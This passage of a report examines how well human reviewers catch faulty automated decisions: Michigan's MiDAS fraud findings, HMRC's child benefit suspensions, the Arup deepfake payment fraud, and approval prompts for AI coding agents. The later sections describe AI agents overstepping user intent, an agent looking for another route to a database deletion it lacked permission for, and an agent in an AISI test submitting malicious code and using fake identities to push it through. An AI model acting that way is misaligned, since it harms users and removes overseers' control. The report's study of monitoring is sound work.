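The 72% probably includes some people who had committed fraud. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer now supplied weekly wage figures, and it said employers were often slow to cooperate. It was right to withdraw findings it couldn't support, but a reversal doesn't show that the claimant was innocent.

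Investigators may also have lacked the same data as the program. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, of a major fault in importing data into the system, so it often accused people based on incomplete information. Anyone who checked an accusation against the same database would have lacked the same information.

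This is a problem for testing reviewers with planted errors. If the agency had written test cases according to its own rules, it would have marked a finding based on averaged wages as correct. Investigators could have caught every planted error while confirming thousands of unsupported accusations in their ordinary work. To detect a bad rule, someone has to check a sample of confirmed cases against evidence the system did not use, such as payslips.

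### Refunds, lawsuits and new rules

The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes its agreement with the claimants who had sued in 2015. The agreement kept trained staff in charge of all potential fraud cases and required wage records that the agency could attribute to a particular week. The agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email and put off collecting money while an appeal was pending.

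The requirement to use weekly wages probably protects claimants more than the requirement to involve staff, because staff had been involved in thousands of the old cases and had confirmed findings based on averages. A critic quoted by Metro Times complained that the agency was still following abusive standards, "even if now they're administering that through individuals rather than a computerized system".

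Appeals still often succeeded after automatic findings ended. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they heard, including decisions that weren't about fraud. People choose whether to appeal, so this isn't an error rate for all decisions. The judges also often heard facts that the agency didn't have when it made its decision.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In the interim count of staff-involved cases, only 13% of reversals led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. Refunds also could not undo all the harm the accusations caused. Carr describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later.

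The agency had little financial reason to look for false accusations. Michigan Public reported that penalties and interest paid by people accused of fraud had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. To help balance the budget, the state legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund that held this money.

The five claimants had little success in federal court. In 2020 the judge found strong evidence that the system's procedures had denied people basic due process, but refused to let the case proceed as a class action because different faults had harmed different claimants. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). In a separate state case, *Bauserman*, a judge approved a $20 million settlement in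 January 2024 for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

### The missing check on British child benefit

Investigators in Michigan had a faulty rule. When HMRC, the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for thousands of families in 2025, its staff lacked a record that could have shown some of the accusations were wrong.

HMRC pays child benefit to people who live in the UK, and some continue to claim it after moving abroad. To find them, HMRC began comparing its list of claimants with the Home Office's travel records. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked HMRC's Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which cover wages and tax, for evidence that the claimant still had a UK job. If they found it, they dropped the case. Otherwise, HMRC suspended the benefit and asked the claimant to prove they lived in the UK.

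HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025 without this initial PAYE check. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made each suspension manually. That may legally count as human involvement, but the staff had to decide without the payroll evidence their colleagues had used in the pilot.

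The findings needed review because the travel records were unreliable. The records included passengers who had booked a trip and then cancelled it. They covered only flights, so a person who flew out and returned by ferry appeared never to have come back. So did residents of Northern Ireland who flew home through the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who lost the benefit over a five-day holiday in Vienna two years earlier, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow.

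The government's explanation for dropping the check changed. On 7 November 2025, a minister said that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. In an answer on 19 November, also published by Parallel Parliament, the government said the check was dropped "to streamline the process". Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, added that HMRC had made the change at an operational level.

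According to the auditors, HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Reading PAYE records takes some judgment, because a pension or a company directorship can look like a current job. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary workers and moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. Staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks. Calls from claimants increased in October, and within weeks HMRC had trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the check.

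The audit's figures, from April 2026, make it possible to estimate how much the check was worth.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches that HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Dropped because of PAYE records | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 |

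If everyone dropped because of PAYE records was eligible, the check whose removal caused a scandal caught only 27% of the wrong matches in the pilot and 38% in the expansion. If HMRC had run the simplified check first, it would have spared 5,327 people a suspension but still suspended more than 8,800 who were eligible. PAYE records don't cover the self-employed, and a parent without a job may not appear in them either.

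In the pilot, 54% of matches were ineligible claimants, compared with 38% in the expansion. Removing the check can't explain the difference, because the auditors counted the cases dropped for PAYE reasons in both totals. HMRC thinks the main reason is that it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The expansion also covered five years of travel instead of one, a change HMRC noticed only after it had begun.

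The pilot made HMRC too confident, because it tested a process with more experienced staff and more evidence than the one HMRC later used. In November 2025 the government still expected most of the suspensions to prove correct. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 14,400 of the claimants (61%) eligible, its chief executive reported (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

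As in Michigan, early counts were misleading, here because eligible claimants were quicker to clear. At the end of December 2025, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in only 8% of closed cases, which could have suggested that 92% of suspensions were wrong. The ineligible share rose to 41% by February, then fell to 39% as some claimants successfully challenged the decision.

Even the 39% may include people who were entitled to the benefit, because HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not respond, and some of them may have missed the letter or given up on it. For trips to most European countries, the form had 73 questions. Michigan's rule was harsher because it treated an unanswered form as proof of fraud. In both places, a failure to reply could make the computer's match look correct.

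HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and restored the PAYE check to the start of the process. It also added ferry and rail records and excluded residents of Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. In the first 650 or so cases it closed, almost half of the claimants were ineligible. The rest had been wrongly suspected, but those who replied in time kept receiving their money while HMRC checked.

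## Employees making payments on AI-faked instructions

An employee who receives a faked payment order is reviewing AI output, usually without knowing an AI was involved. A criminal made that output to deceive them, whereas Michigan's investigators were reviewing accusations from their own agency's computer. The faked order takes effect only if somebody releases the money, so that person is the last check on it.

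A criminal tailors a fake payment instruction to the employee who will read it, whereas a translation system's mistakes aren't tailored to the translator who reviews them. The criminal can also keep rewriting the message or try other companies until somebody pays. Employees see very few fakes, because nearly all the payment orders that reach a finance department are genuine.

### The Arup fraud

Arup is a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. It said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside.

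The Hong Kong government says the supposed CFO invited the employee to a group video conference about the confidential transactions. The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* describes a call with four to six other people, including some the employee recognised as finance staff from headquarters. Kong reports in *'Everyone looked real'* that police said everyone except the employee was fake.

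The criminals had made the video in advance from public clips and the officer's voice, so nobody on the call could talk with the employee. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting and sent further orders by instant message, according to China Daily (2024). Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud about a week later when they checked with headquarters, Global News reports. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

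Arup said that the criminals had not broken into its internal systems and that its finances remained stable. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

The employee's suspicion worked as a check on the first message. But the same criminals who sent that message were also behind the video call that seemed to settle the matter. The employee may also have treated the familiar faces on the call as a second opinion, since several colleagues appeared to know about the transaction.

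The employee contacted headquarters through a channel the criminals didn't control only after the money had gone, and that exposed the fraud immediately. A question during the meeting might also have exposed it, because a recording can't answer. Questions are less dependable against a live fake. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints of internet crime, describes job applicants who may have used cloned voices in online interviews.

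Arup declined to give details while police were investigating, so it isn't clear whether the firm required a second approver or whether a bank questioned any of the transfers, which averaged more than HK$13 million. If there was a second approver, they also let the payments through.

### How well people recognise fakes

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, on how well people recognise deepfakes, which are AI-generated media designed to look or sound real. People classified material correctly 55.5% of the time, but the confidence interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so they may have done no better than guessing, which would score about 50%. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, but the audio figure comes from only eight results and is very uncertain.

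A newer analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. Across 36 studies, people were 56.1% accurate, which was better than chance. They did better on real faces than on fake ones.

Detection accuracy varies a lot between experiments. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of fakes, and were equally confident about both. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and were right about whether the speaker was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The human speakers were reading scripts with the "ums" written in, so some may have sounded unnatural.

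An employee on the phone is more likely to wonder whether a voice belongs to the boss than whether it is synthetic. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2025 study with cloned voices of more than 200 speakers. Listeners thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), where listeners judged a clone and its original to be different people in 41% of their answers. But judging from the study's overall figures, they also gave that answer for about a fifth of the pairs in which both recordings were real. An employee who hangs up whenever a voice sounds slightly wrong will therefore hang up on the real boss fairly often.

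### What training adds

Training helps people spot fake videos, but less than an employer might hope. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people watched 40 videos from each of two collections and judged whether each video was real. They judged 63% of one collection and 60% of the other correctly, and learned the right answer after each video. When they judged the same videos again, they still got only 68% right. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

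In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. Half of the single images were fake. Some participants then took general training, a five-minute video with ten practice questions about faults common in AI faces. Others had a shorter lesson on the one generator they would be tested on. The table shows their accuracy on single images before and after training.

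| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% to 68% | 58% to 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% to 72% | 65% to 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% to 77% | 70% to 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% to 81% | 89% to 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% to 76% | 82% to 94% |

Faces from the newer generators were not harder to detect, partly because they often looked too perfect. Accuracy had not declined significantly among the 342 people who returned five months later. These results are better than most earlier studies found, but a company doesn't know which generator a criminal will use, so it can offer only the general course. That course made almost no difference to accuracy on GPT-5 faces and reduced it on Stable Diffusion faces. The researchers also used the generators' images without retouching, whereas a criminal can discard any fake that looks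 wrong.

Software can detect fakes better than people can. Automatic detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on one of Hashmi's two collections. But Guo and colleagues warn that detectors often do worse on fakes from generators they weren't trained on.

### When nobody says to look for a fake

In most of these experiments, people knew that some of the material was fake, whereas a finance employee opens a message to act on it.

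Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether people notice deepfakes in a study of 1,093 people in the UK. One group watched five real clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and a second group saw a deepfake in place of one of them. Afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

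The researchers told a third group that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% of that group selected only the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random. Nearly half selected more than one clip, so the warning seems to have made people suspicious of the real videos too.

The clips were harmless, so viewers had only the picture and sound to judge by. An order to move millions in secret is odd no matter who appears to give it. The Arup employee doubted the request before seeing any faces, which suggests that employees should pay more attention to the request itself than to how real the message looks.

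In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in each video was the person named, which is a little closer to the question an employee faces. They were right about 81% of all the videos and 73% of the fakes. But being asked this prompted them to check who was speaking, which a busy employee may not think to do.

The best evidence from ordinary settings concerns email. Many organisations test their staff with imitation phishing emails, which are in effect planted errors. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews several such tests. In one, 7,225 undergraduates received imitation phishing emails. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did so when the email threatened their course registration, so the catch rate depends heavily on the content of the message. Clicking a link is a smaller step than sending money, so these figures can't be applied directly to payments.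 A company could run a similar test with a cloned voice if it blocked any resulting payment.

Even fairly good detection would not work as a routine check. Suppose one payment order in 10,000 is fake, and an employee judges them as well as the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* judged videos. The employee would have a 72% chance of catching the fake, but would also doubt about 2,100 genuine orders. No finance department could refuse that many, so an employee's doubt is useful only if there is an easy way to check whether the order is genuine.

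### Checks that work against a perfect fake

In a call-back, an employee phones the person who supposedly gave the order and asks whether they did. The number has to come from the company's own records, because a number in the message may lead to the criminal. Replying to the email is no safer, since criminals sometimes control the sender's real account. A call-back can still fail if criminals have taken over the person's phone number, which is called SIM swapping, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025.

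An employee who believes that the boss wants secrecy may be reluctant to phone to confirm the request. A company can avoid this problem by requiring a call before any large payment to a new account, so that calling doesn't imply an accusation. If a company adds 1,000 new accounts a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work.

A second approver helps only if they don't rely on the same evidence as the first. If each approver would catch 60% of fakes, two who judge independently would catch 84%, but the figure stays near 60% if the second relies on the first's approval. A second approver who had joined the Arup meeting would have watched the same recording. It would be safer for the second approver to call the requester back, using contact details that didn't come from the first approver.

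A delay before the first payment to a new account gives people time to find out that something is wrong. The delay should apply automatically, based on the amount and the account. An expert quoted by Construction Briefing recommends making a payment harder to send immediately if the employee thinks it might be "a bit dodgy", but the Arup employee had stopped being suspicious. Someone also has to check the payment during the delay. The Arup employee took about a week to contact headquarters, long after a one-day hold would have expired.

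There is little public evidence on how many frauds these checks prevent, perhaps because companies seldom report a payment they never made. The FBI's attempts to freeze stolen money give some idea of how much timing matters. In 2025 its recovery team asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 after an email impersonating their lawyers, and the full amount was still in the receiving account. The team can help only when it learns of a fraud, and the amount frozen equals about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

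The FBI also describes a fraud that bank staff stopped, although it doesn't say whether AI was involved. In March 2025 its team had an account frozen after a Missouri house buyer received false payment instructions. The following month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank told the Oregon bank about the freeze and asked it to confirm the instructions. The instructions were fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the money. The receiving bank's staff could question the payment without judging whether a message looked genuine, because they knew about the freeze and the city's employee did not.

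### Warnings to customers

Many banks warn customers about scams before a payment, but a general warning leaves the decision with the person the criminal has already convinced. If a bank had asked the Arup employee whether the transfers might be fraudulent, they could have answered that the CFO had explained everything on a video call.

There is little good evidence on how many payments such warnings stop. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested AI alerts by showing three groups a video of a staged call from a supposed prosecutor, with alerts for two of the groups. Participants filled in a survey and had none of their own money at risk, so the experiment can't establish whether an alert would stop a real transfer.

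Warnings about a particular fraud appear more promising. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them hadn't realised they were being scammed. The agency estimates its warnings saved them about $226 million. That figure depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid, and private investors may respond differently from employees. But the FBI told these people something new about their own case, which a standard message on a payment screen can't do.

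### How much of this fraud uses AI

Officials usually classify frauds like the one against Arup as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or other trusted contact to obtain a payment. In its figures for 2025, the FBI separately counts complaints that mention AI.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
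| Those mentioning AI | 135 | $30.3 million |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion |
| Those mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million |

AI therefore appears in about 1% of the losses from business email compromise. The true share is probably higher, because victims can report AI only if they know or suspect that the criminal used it, and a well-written email doesn't show whether AI was involved. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The reported losses are also small enough that one case could greatly change the total. Arup lost nearly as much in Hong Kong as the victims in all 135 American complaints combined.

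Total losses from business email compromise have not surged as voice and video cloning have improved. They were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Criminals may be using AI to replace older methods that already worked, such as ordinary forged emails. Calling the person supposedly making the request on a known number would stop either kind of fraud.

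## Users approving the actions of AI agents

A company can require a phone call before every large payment to a new account because such payments are fairly rare, but programmers who work with AI agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. If the agent is about to delete the wrong files or send data to the wrong place, the person clicking "approve" may be the last check.

Most of the public data comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. Claude Code's original default mode required it to ask for the user's approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

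### From request to click

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes adapted from the company's log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate versions of a program's code that people work on in parallel. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

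When approval prompts are on, Claude Code pauses to show the user any such command before running it. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about similar commands.

When an agent asks for approval to delete branches, the user can read the command and whatever the agent has written about it. But a command that selects branches by pattern doesn't necessarily list the ones it will delete, and it doesn't show whether a colleague still needs one of them. If the user meant only the branches on their own machine, they will catch the misunderstanding only if they recognise from the command's wording that it acts on the shared server. A prompt can show even less when the agent asks to run a script it has written, because the command may be little more than a file name.

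AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, warns customers against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. But showing the reasoning is also risky. Evaluators at MIT Solve followed bad advice more readily when it came with a rationale. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions. The designers removed both from the check's input, partly to keep the agent's arguments from causing a bad decision. When an agent proposes deleting branches, a list of those branches would probably help the user more than the agent's argument for deleting them.

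### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of all commands. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the automated check allowed 99.6%. Those actions may differ from the ones users have to approve, but the result suggests that a very good reviewer could approve an even higher share than users do.

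Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, because it is in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. Users may also reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly as permissive as allowing everything. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, replacing tedious prompts with no review.

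Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit them.

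Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the agent work instead of approving each step. That can be sensible for edits, which the user can undo, but a deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting an error. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

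Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change with session length.

The testers would have added very little protection to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16.

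Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more dangerous commands than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic benefits commercially when people let its agent run for longer, and it didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Still, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

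Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups may have involved different work, since Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where a mistake does more harm.

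### Amazon's case against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in a June 2026 interview with The Register that human approval breaks down under repetition, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Brandwine compared approvers to a new nurse in a hospital emergency room, who responds to every alarm at first but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. People repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions also start well, Brandwine said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

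Anthropic's experiment supports the second half of that claim better than the first. The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, but they missed about five in six even early on. Fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers, because they also needed to understand the commands and have a reason to care about the effects.

Brandwine would instead hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that it acted on behalf of a particular employee. Being held responsible might make people more careful about which tasks and what access they give an agent. But accountability can't restore a deleted database, so Amazon also limits what its agents can do.

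Other parts of Amazon still rely on human review. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in a single week in March 2026. Amazon responded by requiring more reviews of AI-assisted changes by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was already in a position to check the agent's advice, but was also the person who had asked for help. A senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date.

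Amazon's two positions are compatible. A senior engineer reviewing a finished change can see all of it and has time to think, while a user facing a permission prompt sees one step of an unfinished job.

The user also knows what they meant, which the software has to infer. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had allowed, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval prompt can immediately tell whether they meant to allow that.

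### The student and the maintainer

Human review stopped an attack by an AI agent in July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that a human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the project, refused the code.

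The first person known to have spotted the malicious update to myNetwork, a network scanning program, had no official role in the project. Reuters (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for open-source projects to contribute to, to improve his portfolio. He posted a warning about the update.

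Replies insisting that the code was harmless made Demir doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he confirmed his suspicion by running the code in an isolated environment and using Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. The maintainer then rejected the update for security reasons and confirmed that it was malicious.

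Demir had a reason to read the code closely because finding a flaw would help his portfolio, even though he had no software of his own to protect. He also had the skill to test the code, and running it gave him evidence that didn't depend on the people arguing with him. The employee at Arup could have gotten similarly independent evidence by calling a known number.

The maintainer had created myNetwork and so knew what the program was supposed to do. Accepting malicious code would have endangered its users and the maintainer's reputation. The maintainer could also easily refuse the update, because the program would keep working without it. By contrast, someone using a coding agent holds up their own work when they refuse a command.

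Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so it isn't clear whether they would have caught the code without Demir's warning. Few small projects can count on a stranger having the time to help. AISI says that in several cases in the test, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Saving approval for what can't be undone

If people review badly because they see too many harmless requests, one remedy is to ask them only about actions that could do lasting damage. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs actions in the lowest tier alone, notifies a person about those in the middle tier, and waits for approval of those in the highest. Software filters out actions that break the rules before a person sees them.

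If an agent takes 1,000 actions and two are dangerous, a user who has to approve all of them sees one dangerous request in 500. If the software sends the user only 20, including both dangerous ones, the user sees one in ten, and people are much better at finding things that turn up that often. The user can also spend several minutes on each request. But if the software wrongly decides that a dangerous action doesn't need approval, nobody reviews it.

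Sorting commands is difficult because the same one can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Resetting a project's files may destroy hours of work if the user hasn't saved it to the project's history. Anthropic has therefore added checks for where code is being sent and whether there is unsaved work.

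### Limiting what the agent can reach

An organisation can also make some mistakes impossible, or at least contain them, by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't touch the rest of the computer or the network. This doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

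Amazon sets a maximum level of access for each agent and narrows it further for particular tasks. According to Brandwine, an agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it. Explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live service gave "dramatically better results", although The Next Web's article includes no figures. An explanation can't replace the access limit because the agent can ignore it.

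*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer product that blocks an agent's actions if they violate a company's policies. AWS announced it in December 2026. It uses automated reasoning to prove mathematically that an action complies with a rule. The proof is less useful if the rule is faulty, as Michigan's investigators discovered when they correctly applied such a rule.

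### What automated checks catch and cost

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an AI model that judges each action. It has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through a fast filter designed to err on the side of flagging them. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning.

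Anthropic's engineers tested both stages on ordinary actions, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 simulated data leaks.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real oversteps, the true miss rate could plausibly range from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee refused the action, so human review had already caught them. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

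By the break-even rule, the full check reduces the number of errors only if more than about one action in 200 is an overstep. Counting errors understates the check's value, because a wrongly allowed action might delete a database, while a wrongly blocked one usually only has to be retried once. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On most plans, Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users for the extra computing the check uses.

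Small differences in reliability matter more over a long task. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (the exact figure is 37% if errors are independent). If a reviewer corrected 13.6% of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command, the chance would rise to 42%. Correcting 89% of them, the automated check's rate, would raise it to 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because ordinary mistakes may be harder to catch than flagrantly dangerous commands.

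The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that users were interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that used its automated check. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't be compared to measure how much interruptions fell, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions. Neither measures how many dangerous actions got through.

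The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that Anthropic's check still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of these attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the check, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.
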